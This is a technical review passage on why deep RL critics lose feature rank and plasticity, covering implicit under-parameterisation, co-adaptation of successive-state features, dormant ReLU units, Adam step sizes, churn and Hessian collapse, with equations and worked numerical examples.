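The theorem also covers normal matrices, which have perpendicular eigenvectors, so each singular value is the absolute value of an eigenvalue. For these, Kumar and colleagues claim a fall only along a subsequence of rounds. Even that is doubtful if there are large negative eigenvalues. With eigenvalues −0.95 and 0.5, the singular values of M_k are 0.05 and 1.5 at k = 2 but approach 0.51 and 2, and they are more equal in every later round than at k = 2. Under the theorem, the ratio for M_k also never exceeds the ratio for S. In the table's example that bound would be 0.53, and the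 ratio is above it for the first three rounds.

Real tasks often have transition matrices that are far from normal, because an agent may be unable to return directly to the state it just left. Kumar and colleagues show that a similar result holds for almost all matrices if rank is defined with eigenvalues instead of singular values. The two definitions gave nearly the same curves for the features of their trained networks. S depends on an idealised kernel that they could not compute, so they had no direct test. More fundamentally, a kernel machine never changes its features. M_k maps rewards to Q-values, so it is at best a proxy for the feature matrix Φ.

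### Why large singular values grow faster

The second model, a deep linear network, lets the features change. Such a network has several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. It computes only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the layers are multiplied together. The product of the m feature layers is W_φ = W_m…W₁, and the Q-value is w·W_φx for an input x that combines state and action. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feature layers are balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers have the same singular values along matching directions.

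A direction with singular value σ in the whole product then has σ^(1/m) in each layer. When one layer changes, the other m − 1 layers multiply the effect by σ^((m−1)/m). The gradient that drives the change passes through the same layers and picks up the same factor. Adding up the contributions of the m layers gives

dσ/dt = m·g·σ^(2−2/m)

where g is the strength with which the loss pulls on that direction. With three feature layers and equal pulls, a direction with σ = 1 grows about 21 times as fast as one with σ = 0.1. The larger value started only ten times ahead, so the ratio between them widens. With two feature layers, the fewest that the analysis allows, equal pulls leave the ratio unchanged.

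Training rarely changes all the singular values of the features equally. For a critic with a single output, the gradient with respect to W_φ is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so at any moment it changes the features along only one direction. If the singular vectors stabilize, only one singular value can keep growing. Kumar and colleagues found that the larger singular values of the features grew disproportionately fast on Seaquest and other Atari games, which can by itself lower the thresholded rank.

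None of this requires bootstrapping. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) derived the same kind of growth law for supervised problems, with a small learning rate and weights that start near zero, and found that the preference for low rank gets stronger with depth. Under a fixed target, this preference is temporary. In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020), the effective rank approaches that of the target step by step, as gradient descent learns one group of directions after another. More gradient steps in a round therefore lower the rank only while the leading directions are still growing. If reducing the loss requires smaller Q-values, g is negative, the largest singular values shrink fastest, and the rank can rise.

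The simplifying assumptions about the weights seem fairly safe for linear networks. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that noise from random batches does not fundamentally change the way these networks learn one direction after another. Their experiments showed qualitatively the same behaviour without balanced weights. These results don't carry over directly to a critic with ReLUs, because different inputs activate different units, so no single matrix W_φ describes the features.

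### How the loss compounds across rounds

To connect one round to the next, Kumar and colleagues replace gradient descent with an optimisation problem. They assume that the network ends round k at the weights that minimise

E_k + λ_k·srank(W_φ)

where E_k is the squared error on the targets and λ_k > 0 is the strength of a preference for low rank.

In the simplest case, there are no rewards or discounting and each state leads only to itself, so the targets are the network's own previous outputs. Keeping the old weights gives zero error at the old rank, so a minimiser with any error must have a lower rank to compensate. The next round then fits this lower-rank function and can again accept some error in exchange for a lower rank. If the targets never changed, every round would have the same minimiser, and the rank would drop once and stay there.

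In general, rewards and transitions alter the targets, which may then need more directions. Let c_k be the most that they can add in round k. If the network can represent the new targets exactly, comparing the minimiser with that exact solution gives

srank_k ≤ srank_(k−1) + c_k − E_k/λ_k

Over successive rounds, the change in rank depends on how many directions new targets add and how many the preference for low rank removes. Early in training, the targets change a lot and c_k may be large. Near the fixed point of the Bellman equation, each target is almost the same as the previous Q-value. A tiny change to the features is then enough to represent the new targets, and it leaves the thresholded rank unchanged provided that the leading directions hold slightly more than 99 per cent of the total, so c_k = 0. Because the rank is a whole number, any remaining error then means that it must fall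 by at least one.

This would explain why the rank fell only after a period of successful learning, and why the fall began near the peak in returns. Kumar and colleagues prove the result for one round of fitting at a time, because the loss of rank may push the critic away from the fixed point. In a small experiment with a deep linear network, drops in rank coincided with growing distance from the fixed point. Kumar and colleagues also estimated how much the transitions contributed to c_k on Seaquest, leaving out the rewards. This contribution was mostly negative in one pair of runs and small or positive in the other.

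The rank penalty is the model's weak point. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true form of the preference and that they chose this one for simplicity. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that no explicit formula is known even for matrix factorisation, where rank minimisation is a useful heuristic. Because λ_k is taken to be positive in every round, each round favours a lower rank by assumption. The model shows how losses of rank could accumulate, but it does not establish that gradient descent on a real critic produces them. The remedy Kumar and colleagues propose, a penalty on the spread of the singular values, does not depend on the model being right.

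### Bootstrapping without loss of rank

A different linear model gives the opposite result. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, give every state its own adjustable feature vector, so that the values are V = Φw. Let e be the vector of expected TD errors and D a diagonal matrix of how often each state occurs. Up to a learning rate, the features then change according to

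dΦ/dt = D·e·wᵀ

Suppose the last layer learns so much faster than the features that w is always the TD fixed point for the current Φ. The weighted errors are then perpendicular to every feature (ΦᵀDe = 0), so Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0 and ΦᵀΦ stays constant. The singular values of Φ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, so they and every measure of rank based on them also stay constant.

If both layers learn at the same speed, the same algebra shows that ΦᵀΦ − wwᵀ is constant. The features can then change in size only along w. As w grows, the thresholded rank may drop because one direction becomes dominant while the others keep their original strength.

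In this model the states share no hidden layers, so updating one state's features does not change the others. That may be why the model resembles the gridworld with a separate input for each cell, where Kumar and colleagues found almost no loss of rank. The model does not lead directly to a remedy. When Tang and Munos raised the learning rate of the last layer in their Atari agents, performance usually got worse, apparently because the earlier layers received less of the learning signal.

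### Feature learning and convergence in nonlinear critics

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 study nonlinear networks. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse two-layer ReLU critics in a family of artificial H-stage tasks whose Q-values depend on unknown quadratic functions of a d-dimensional observation. They prove that the first informative TD update already moves the hidden weights towards the right quadratic function. The full update's response to the quadratic signal is 2(d + 1) times as large as that of an update that uses the same data and targets but changes only the last layer. For a ten-dimensional observation, it is 22 times as large.

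In these tasks, bootstrapping can also create useful features at stages that have no reward. Suppose the two actions at the next stage have estimated values c + βg and c − βg, where g is a quadratic feature of the next state and β is positive. The target uses the larger value, c + β|g|. Because |g| is correlated with g in these tasks, the target contains information about g even if β is still inaccurate. The earlier stage can start learning from this target at once, and its targets improve as the later stage's estimates do.

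These results apply to training conditions nearly opposite to a high update-to-data ratio. Each gradient update uses n new episodes of H steps, a ratio of 1/(Hn), and the agent then discards the data. Each stage has its own network, so the targets never come from the weights being updated. The analysis tracks prediction error and gives no result on effective rank. Still, it shows that targets from an imperfect critic do not necessarily degrade the features.

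In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) study when bootstrapped learning converges. An ordinary TD update is a semi-gradient because it treats the target as a constant even though the target depends on the same weights. The updates therefore need not descend any fixed loss, and they can oscillate or diverge. Both this paper and an earlier analysis, *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020), study two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, but the earlier guarantee applied to the best point reached during training, not the final one.

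Settai and colleagues add random noise of strength τ and a penalty on large weights. If the target stood still, the network would approach its best fit at a rate ρτ, where ρ depends on the network and the penalty. The target does move, and a constant L_p measures how strongly that movement disturbs the fit. They prove that learning converges exponentially to a unique solution if

ρτ > L_p

The gap between the critic and the best fit to its current target then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(ρτ − L_p)t). For this to hold, the critic must approach its target faster than the target moves away. The same condition, with a different constant, applies to a form of Q-learning that, like SAC, rewards randomness in the policy.

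The noise and weight penalty used to guarantee convergence also bias the learned values. The bound on this bias grows with √(τ/(1 − γ)), so it is looser for long horizons. The proof also assumes that each unit's output is bounded. Because the critic's value is the average of these outputs, the units must be able to output values near 100 to represent Q-values that large, and the weight penalty sufficient for convergence grows with the size of the outputs.

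The noise prevents all the units from ending up with identical weights, but the theorem gives no lower limit on effective rank. It also assumes infinite width, continuous training and exact averages over the data, so it does not cover the repeated use of a small buffer. Settai and colleagues illustrated the idea with finite networks on simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout. On Asterix, the TD error of the unregularised critic fell and then rose, and the weight penalty suppressed most of the rise. On Breakout, the critic was stable without the penalty. Adding noise made little further difference in either game. They did not estimate ρ or L_p, so it is not known whether any of these critics met the condition.

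## How features of successive states become alike

Training on a transition changes Q(s,a), but it usually changes Q(s′,a′) too, because the same weights produce both. The critic's target then moves along with its prediction. For a change in the last layer, the size of the change in Q(s′,a′) depends on the dot product of the two feature vectors, φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′). Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *DR3* that this dot product can keep growing throughout training, although no term in the TD loss encourages it. They call this growth "feature co-adaptation".

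### The role of the next action

In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained critics offline with four kinds of target, using 1 per cent of the data that an earlier DQN agent had stored for two Atari games.

| Method | Next action in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression on observed returns | None | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | The action the earlier agent took in s′ | Low and stable |
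| TD-learning | An average over actions its policy might have taken in s′ | Kept growing |
| Q-learning | The action with the highest Q-value in s′ | Kept growing |

With Q-learning, the dot products became extremely large while the average Q-value stayed fairly steady, so exploding values alone don't explain the growth. With TD-learning, however, the Q-values eventually became inaccurate.

Offline SARSA and TD-learning estimate the value of the same policy, and their targets agree on average. However, TD-learning also evaluates actions that the policy could have taken but that are missing from the dataset, which Kumar and colleagues call out-of-sample actions. They repeated the comparison in two gridworlds with 256 transitions from a policy that took the best action 70 per cent of the time. The dot products for both methods rose together at first, but those for TD-learning then grew faster,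 while those for SARSA levelled off or fell.

This result limits the conclusion from the experiments on implicit under-parameterisation, where bootstrapping seemed enough to lower the rank. Offline SARSA also bootstraps, but its dot products stayed flat. Kumar and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping alone does not cause co-adaptation, and that out-of-sample actions are critical. The findings do not strictly conflict, because this comparison measured dot products and average Q-values, not rank. A critic trained with offline SARSA might still lose rank while its dot products stay low.

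It is also unclear whether the explanation applies to the Atari data. It requires the next pair (s′,a′) to be a training input for SARSA, and Kumar and colleagues state that it was. But if they drew their 1 per cent sample one transition at a time, only about one sampled transition in a hundred would have its successor in the sample too. The same doubt applies to the small gridworld experiment if its transitions were not consecutive.

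Co-adaptation also appeared with conservative Q-learning, despite its safeguards against actions that are rare in the dataset. In another test, Kumar and colleagues started DQN and conservative Q-learning from a critic that already performed well and had small dot products. Performance fell immediately and the dot products rose, even though the critics generally fit their targets with small training loss.

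### An implicit preference for similar gradients

A critic with far more weights than training transitions can fit its targets exactly in many ways. Noise from random batches keeps moving the weights among these solutions. Earlier theory showed that, in supervised learning, such noise can favour solutions whose outputs barely change when the weights change slightly. Kumar and colleagues extended this analysis to bootstrapped targets by adding Gaussian noise to each TD update.

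Let gᵢ be the gradient of Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) with respect to all the weights, and gᵢ′ the gradient of Q(sᵢ′,aᵢ′). For the simplest form of accumulated noise, and up to a constant factor, the implicit regulariser is

R(θ) = Σ‖gᵢ‖² − γ Σ gᵢ·gᵢ′

with gᵢ′ treated as a constant when differentiating. The theorem concerns weights θ* that give zero TD error on every transition. Near θ*, the matrix G = Σ gᵢ(gᵢ − γgᵢ′)ᵀ describes how the TD update responds to a small change in the weights. The theorem gives two conditions for θ* to be stable under noise:

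- No eigenvalue of G has a negative real part, and any complex eigenvalue has a positive real part.
- R is stationary at θ* along every direction in which G is zero.

To first order, the TD loss does not push the weights along directions where G is zero, so even a weak bias toward certain weights can determine where they settle.

The sum of ‖gᵢ‖², which favours small gradients, also appears in supervised learning, but the sum of gᵢ·gᵢ′ appears only with bootstrapping. This second sum has a minus sign in R, so R is lower when the gradients on the two sides of a Bellman update point the same way. Intuitively, a small random change ν in the weights changes the TD error by (gᵢ − γgᵢ′)·ν. If the two gradients are similar, the prediction and the target move together, and the error barely changes. For the last layer alone, the gradient is φ, so gᵢ·gᵢ′ becomes the feature dot product φ·φ′.

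The published formula for R appears to be missing a factor of ½. In the proof, the weights are pushed in the direction that would reduce ½Σ‖gᵢ − γgᵢ′‖² with gᵢ′ held constant, so the sum of ‖gᵢ‖² in R should be multiplied by ½. This correction makes the similarity term stronger relative to the term that penalises large gradients, so each gᵢ is drawn towards γ times the gradient of its successor.

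This explains why offline SARSA is stable. If every next state-action pair is also a training input, training pulls each gradient towards a slightly smaller copy of another, so they all tend to shrink. Training does not pull the gradient at an out-of-sample pair in this way, so that gradient may stay large or grow as the shared weights change. The theorem does not determine how large it will become.

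The result depends on strong assumptions: a fixed dataset and policy, a small learning rate, and Gaussian noise. The matrix G, the noise and the training gradients must also span the same subspace, with their main directions roughly aligned. The simple formula for R further assumes that the accumulated noise is equally strong in all directions, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the noise's true form is unknown.

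Zero TD error is probably the least realistic assumption for online agents. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, object that critics rarely get close to it. The small losses in the offline Atari runs partly support the assumption, but Kang and colleagues' online critic was far from fitting the data in its replay buffer.

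### What similarity does to learning

The effect on learning is easiest to see for one transition, with fixed features and no target network. The TD error is

δ = r + γw·φ′ − w·φ

A gradient step changes the final-layer weights to w + αδφ, where α is the learning rate. This raises the prediction by αδ‖φ‖² and the target by αδγφ·φ′. The new error is therefore

δ_new = δ·(1 − α(‖φ‖² − γφ·φ′))

For α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a feature vector φ of length 1, the results are as follows.

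| φ·φ′ | Error multiplier per step | Error after 100 steps, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.9495 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.0188 | 640% |

The error shrinks by 10 per cent per step when the features are orthogonal, but by only 0.1 per cent when they are identical, because the target then moves 99 per cent as far as the prediction. When their dot product is 1.2, the target moves further than the prediction and the error grows about 6.4-fold in 100 steps.

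Two vectors of length 1 cannot have a dot product of 1.2. Alignment alone can slow learning a hundredfold, but the error grows in this model only if φ′ is longer than φ. In Kumar and colleagues' Atari experiments, the cosine similarity of successive features was already close to 1, so most of the later growth in dot products must have come from length. On the simulated robot Hopper, cosine similarity fell while the dot products rose, so "alike" only partly describes co-adapted features. A large dot product is also not harmful in itself. If φ and φ′ both double in length, the dot product quadruples, but the target still moves by the same fraction of the prediction's change.

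Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for a whole dataset. Linear TD-learning with fixed features does not converge if

Σφ·φ′ ≥ (1/γ) Σ‖φ‖²

For γ = 0.99, learning fails if the sum of the dot products, Σφ·φ′, exceeds the sum of the squared lengths, Σ‖φ‖², by more than about 1 per cent. Offline SARSA cannot meet this condition if its next state-action pairs are the training pairs in a different order, because Σφ·φ′ is then at most Σ‖φ‖². Learning can also fail when the condition is not met.

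Yue and colleagues extend the multiplier to all the weights and transitions. An update changes the vector of TD errors u to u_new = (I + ηA)u, where η is the learning rate and A contains γ times the dot products between next-pair and training gradients, minus those among the training gradients. Some errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Their analysis also suggests why out-of-sample pairs might have the longer vectors. In a two-layer ReLU network without normalisation, changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. In their diverging offline runs, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, where the critic extrapolates most.

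A target network delays this feedback but does not remove it. If the critic fits a frozen target completely before the next copy, each copy multiplies the error by γφ·φ′/‖φ‖². With γ = 0.99 and ‖φ‖² = 1, this factor is 0.99 for identical features and 1.188 for a dot product of 1.2. Kumar and colleagues tested the delay in a gridworld by copying the weights every 5 to 500 gradient steps. The dot products were lower with a delay of 10 steps than with 5, but rose rapidly with much longer delays, which they could not explain.

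DQN has separate final-layer weights for each action, so a last-layer update for action a affects the target only if a is also the highest-valued action in s′. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a loop that makes this more likely. A reward raises Q(s,a), Q(s′,a) rises too because s′ has similar features, and the maximum then selects a again. In an online agent on the Atari game Alien, the stored action matched the highest-valued next action consistently more often than chance. With 18 actions, chance would give about 1.8 matches in a batch of 32. This is weak evidence for the loop, since the same action is often right in consecutive frames.

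If two successive states have identical features and the agent chooses the same action in both, the only Q-value with zero TD error is r/(1 − γ). A single reward of 1 then gives a value of 100 when γ = 0.99, even if no further reward follows. Similar features can therefore produce a small TD error and a badly wrong value.

Similarity between successive features also does not determine the rank of the whole set, meaning the number of directions it spans. In *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use cosine similarity to control rank, on the grounds that parallel vectors add no new directions. But if features change direction gradually over a long sequence of states, neighbouring features can be similar while the whole set still spans many directions. Kumar and colleagues found that in random ensemble mixture,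 an offline method with 200 output heads on shared features, feature rank stayed high while the dot products of successive features grew.

### Evidence from online agents

Online agents can correct the critic's errors with new data, which offline agents cannot do. If the critic overvalues an action, the policy will probably try it, and the result enters the buffer. At a high update-to-data ratio, the agent collects less new data between updates, so the critic trains more on existing transitions before such corrections arrive. Suppose the buffer holds 5,000 transitions and the batch size is 256. At one update per environment step, the learner takes about 2,400 steps to draw each existing transition another 100 times, on average. At 32 updates per step, it takes about 60 steps. Co-adaptation should therefore get worse at high ratios, but this is an inference, as Kumar and colleagues did not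 analyse online learning.

The best evidence from online training concerns out-of-sample actions rather than features. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) used TD3, an actor-critic method similar to SAC but with a deterministic policy, to train a simulated dog to walk. They held back about 5 per cent of transitions, then returned the simulator to those states and let the current policy act. Even at a ratio of 1, the critic's error was larger on the held-back transitions than on its training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation grew as they raised the ratio from 1 to 8 and 16.

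Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5 per cent of each batch with transitions that a learned model of the environment generated from stored states and the current policy's actions. Performance on the dog tasks, which had stagnated or fallen at higher ratios, now held steady or improved. At a ratio of 8, the benefit disappeared when the generated data used random actions, so extra data alone was not enough. The critic seems to need training on the actions that its targets use, which fits the offline SARSA result.

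Other experiments suggest that this is only part of the problem. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) normalised the last-layer features of SAC's critics, but performance on a task with a simulated fish still fell as the ratio rose to 20. If normalisation gives all feature vectors the same length, a last-layer update cannot move the target further than it moves the prediction, which would rule out runaway growth through the last layer but not slow learning. The gap between the values of the policy's actions and the stored actions also stayed similar as performance fell, although it tracked performance on some other tasks.

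On the fish task, the TD error on held-out transitions predicted the best ratio much better. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* offers a possible reason. It attributes overfitting to the way fitting the training targets changes the targets on unseen transitions, which can raise the error there. Similar features would cause such changes, but neither experiment measured the features' dot products.

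In *Frustratingly Easy Regularization on Representation Can Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Su and colleagues (2022) measured the similarity of the features of successive states online and compared it with a limit derived from the Bellman equation. If w·(φ − γφ′) must equal the reward r, φ and γφ′ have to differ by at least |r|/‖w‖, so features that are too similar cannot account for a large reward. TD3 stayed within the limit on simulated robots with sensor inputs, while CURL, which learns from images with an additional representation-learning loss, exceeded it. The comparison did not vary the update-to-data ratio, so it does not show whether more updates per step make an online critic's features more alike.

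## How changing targets leave units inactive

A critic can also lose feature directions when its units become inactive, or dormant. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units grew steadily while DQN learned Atari games, and also grew in SAC's actor and critic on simulated robots. Their experiments suggest that the constantly changing targets are the main cause.

### Moving targets and moving data

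An online agent's inputs and targets both change during training. To vary only the targets, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With correct labels throughout, the number of dormant units fell over 100 passes through the data. When the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, jumping sharply at each shuffle.

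"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" trained DQN offline on a fixed set of Atari transitions. Dormancy still rose, so units can go dormant without new data. Dormancy fell when fixed random targets replaced the bootstrapped ones, so random targets don't increase dormancy if they stay fixed. Fixing the targets stops them from changing, but it also removes bootstrapping and any growth in the targets' size, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

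Sokar and colleagues also ran DQN at update-to-data ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and found more dormant units and lower scores at higher ratios. They updated the target network every 8,000 steps at the lowest ratio and every 1,000 at the highest. If these are environment steps, every agent made 2,000 gradient updates per target network, but over a run of the same length, the agent at a ratio of 2 had to fit eight times as many sets of targets as the agent at 0.25. Dormancy should therefore increase with the ratio if each new set makes a few units dormant.

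### How a ReLU unit dies

Suppose a unit receives inputs x through incoming weights v, so that its pre-activation is z = v·x and its output is max(0, z). An outgoing weight u carries the output towards the Q-value. When the unit is on, the gradient of the squared error with respect to v is proportional to (Q − y)·u·x, where y is the target. A gradient step of size η on input x therefore changes the pre-activation at any other input x′ by

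Δz(x′) = −η(Q − y)·u·(x·x′)

If x and x′ are the outputs of earlier ReLUs, they contain no negative numbers, so x·x′ is never negative. Errors of the same sign then push the unit in the same direction on every input. For a unit with a positive outgoing weight, death can happen as follows:

1. The targets drop for many transitions at once, so the critic now overestimates most of them by a lot.
2. The gradient grows with the error, and the resulting large step lowers the unit's pre-activation on all inputs.
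3. The pre-activation becomes negative everywhere, so the unit always outputs zero.
4. A ReLU is flat below zero, so no gradient reaches the incoming weights. The outgoing weight gets none either, because its gradient is proportional to the unit's output.

For example, a unit with incoming weights of (0.4, 0.4) has a pre-activation of 0.6 on each of two inputs, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With ηu = 0.1 and an overestimate of 1 on both inputs, one averaged step lowers the pre-activation from 0.6 to 0.49. With an overestimate of 10, the step lowers it from 0.6 to −0.53, and the unit is dead. It can revive only if its inputs change, for instance because earlier layers are still learning through other units.

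Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, observed this kind of shift directly. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for the handwritten digits in MNIST, then reshuffled the labels. At first the network mostly unlearned its confident old answers. During this phase, updates tended to raise or lower a unit's pre-activation on all inputs at once, and the number of dead units jumped. Once the network began to fit the new labels, the gradients became more varied and some units recovered.

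Units that move upwards can also cause trouble if they become active for every input, which makes them linear. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie" units. Unlike dead units, they still receive gradients.

### Steps that are too large for the new targets

The optimiser can make the damaging step larger. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, traced one case to Adam, which updates each weight by

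α·m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v here is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. By default, m keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9 per cent. After a sudden change of target, m catches up with the larger gradients long before v does. Suppose a gradient has been close to zero and then jumps to a constant value. If ε is negligible, the update sizes, in multiples of α, are as follows.

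| Steps after the change | Default decay rates | Both averages keep 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With Adam's default settings, the weights move several times faster than normal for more than a hundred steps, just when the gradients push whole units in one direction. In a network that had to memorise one set of random MNIST labels after another, default Adam left most of the ReLUs inactive. Raising ε and letting the second-moment estimate v adapt faster prevented this.

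Stale averages cannot explain all dormancy, though. Sokar and colleagues' DQN still lost units with ε = 0.00015, far above the common default of 0.00000001. Their SAC agents also lost units, although SAC's target network changes only slightly at each update. Abrupt changes seem to do much more damage than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues varied the fraction of a dataset's labels they replaced at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm, but performance fell much faster at 10 per cent. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also reports that blending one task into the next reduces the loss of plasticity. This evidence suggests that sudden change is a better explanation for DQN, which replaces its target network all at once, than for SAC.

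If large steps make units dormant, smaller steps should leave fewer dormant. When Sokar and colleagues cut DQN's learning rate to a quarter at a ratio of 1, dormancy fell and scores improved, but many units still became dormant. Making the layers two or four times as wide left the dormant share about the same and improved scores only slightly.

They also tried leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Dormancy fell only slightly, but this seems to be weak evidence against the zero-gradient account, because a leaky unit can count as dormant while still receiving some gradient. With negative pre-activations of ordinary size, it outputs about 1 per cent as much as an active unit, which is below the dormancy threshold of 0.1 that they used in these tests.

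### Whether silent units recover

Sokar and colleagues compared the units that were dormant at each point with those that had been dormant earlier, using the overlap coefficient:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The overlap rose during training, which they took as strong evidence that dormant units stay dormant. But the overlap can be high even when many units have recovered. If 100 units have been dormant at some time and 40 of them are dormant now, the overlap is 40/40 = 1, although 60 units have recovered.

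Sokar and colleagues permanently removed every unit that became dormant in DQN, and its scores did not suffer. SAC's scores did not suffer either when they pruned its dormant units every 200,000 steps. The agents evidently did not need these units, whether or not they would have become active again. Any harm from dormancy must come from what the units could have learned if they had stayed active.

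*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared gradient-trained agents with agents trained by neuroevolution, which finds good weights through random variation and selection. On sequences of changing tasks, units stayed dormant longer in the gradient-trained agents, except on MountainCar, a simple control task. This fits the zero-gradient account, because a random change to the weights can reactivate a unit that receives no gradient.

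Units can go dormant without the features collapsing. On the Atari game DemonAttack, Sokar and colleagues' DQN had a thresholded rank of 449 out of 512 after 10 million frames. Reinitialising dormant units during training raised it to 471. Since a silent unit in the last hidden layer adds no direction to the features, at most about 63 of the 512 units can have been silent. This loss is small compared with that in Kumar and colleagues' offline critics, which kept only 20 to 100 directions.

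### Fitting a new target from old weights

To test whether a network with many dormant units can still learn, Sokar and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce the outputs of a successful DQN agent on DemonAttack. One started from random weights and improved steadily. The other started from the weights of a DQN agent that had trained for 40 million frames at a ratio of 1 and had many dormant units. This second network got worse during training, and more of its units became dormant. The targets were fixed, so a badly degraded network may keep losing units even after its targets stop changing. But 40 million frames of training change much else in a network, so the test does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

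Lyle and colleagues had measured the same kind of loss in 2022 by testing target-fitting capacity, or how well a network can fit new targets. They trained a network to match the outputs of a randomly initialised one on 1,000 MNIST images. They then repeated this with a new random network as the target, continuing from the current weights each time, through a sequence of 30 targets. Small networks fitted the later targets worse than the earlier ones. Networks with around a million parameters fitted them better, apparently because they could reuse what they had learned. Some of the larger networks that kept their capacity on smooth targets still lost it when the targets had less structure.

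An Atari agent might fall on either side of that line, so they also tested saved copies of DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts many quantiles of the return. On average, later copies fitted random targets modestly worse in most games. (The test lasted 50,000 training steps according to the main text, but 10,000 according to the appendix.) Numerical feature rank, by contrast, fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards.

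Sparse rewards offer a different route to silence, one that requires no change of target. If an agent finds no reward, every correct value is zero. Lyle and colleagues analysed an idealised critic with a very large number of fixed output heads, in which the features without reward follow

Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP))·Φ(0)

where P is the transition matrix. All the features shrink towards zero, because otherwise some head would give a nonzero value. ReLU features that are already close to zero need only a small random push to get stuck below it. QR-DQN, which has many output heads, had the most dramatic collapse in sparse-reward games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

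### Losing plasticity with few dead units

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether inactive units explain the loss of plasticity in general. They trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks built from image classification, and periodically measured how well a copy of each network could fit random targets in 2,000 steps. The number of inactive units correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. The same was true of feature rank, the size of the weights and the rank of the weight matrices.

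Their 2024 paper shows that a factor can cause plasticity loss even if its correlation with that loss changes sign, which they had earlier argued was impossible. For example, growing weights can make a network harder to train, but a network whose units have all died gets no gradient, so its weights stop growing. The least plastic network may then have only moderately large weights. The 2023 experiments do establish that a network can lose plasticity without many dead units.

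Another cause is the size of the targets. In the 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets plus a constant, keeping these targets fixed throughout the first phase, then gave the networks new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even when those had a mean of zero. The networks seem to have stored the constant along a single feature direction, which grew much larger than the others. Such a direction also lowers every measure of rank that divides each direction's size by the total.

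Critics are often trained on targets like these. With a reward of about 1 per step and γ = 0.99, Q-values approach 100, while the difference between a good action and a bad one may be only about 1. In a task where DQN received a reward of 1 for classifying an image correctly, the network lost plasticity at γ = 0.99 even with layer normalisation. This suggests a second interpretation of Sokar and colleagues' offline experiment, because bootstrapped targets grow as well as move, while the fixed random targets did neither.

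### Churn and the loss of curvature

Two more recent accounts start from the gradients of the network's outputs. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, study how far an update changes outputs on inputs outside the training batch. For a network f and an input x̄ outside the batch, this churn is

C(x̄) = f_θ′(x̄) − f_θ(x̄) ≈ ∇f_θ(x̄)·(θ′ − θ)

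The effect of an update on Q(s′,a′), described above as a source of co-adaptation, is one example of churn. After a gradient step on x, the churn at another input x̄, meaning the change in the network's output there, is proportional to ∇f(x)·∇f(x̄), an entry in the neural tangent kernel matrix. If this matrix loses rank, the gradients for different inputs become more alike, and fitting one input changes the outputs for others more.

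Tang and colleagues found that churn grew as networks lost plasticity over a sequence of tasks. Adding a penalty on churn to the training loss helped preserve the kernel's rank and improved performance in most of 24 test environments. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty also changes the effective step size, so the gain may not come entirely from less correlated gradients.

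Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, look at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a linearised network, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ) at each step. To reduce that error to a fraction c within K steps, the eigenvalue must satisfy

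λ ≥ (1 − c^(1/K))/η ≈ ln(1/c)/(ηK)

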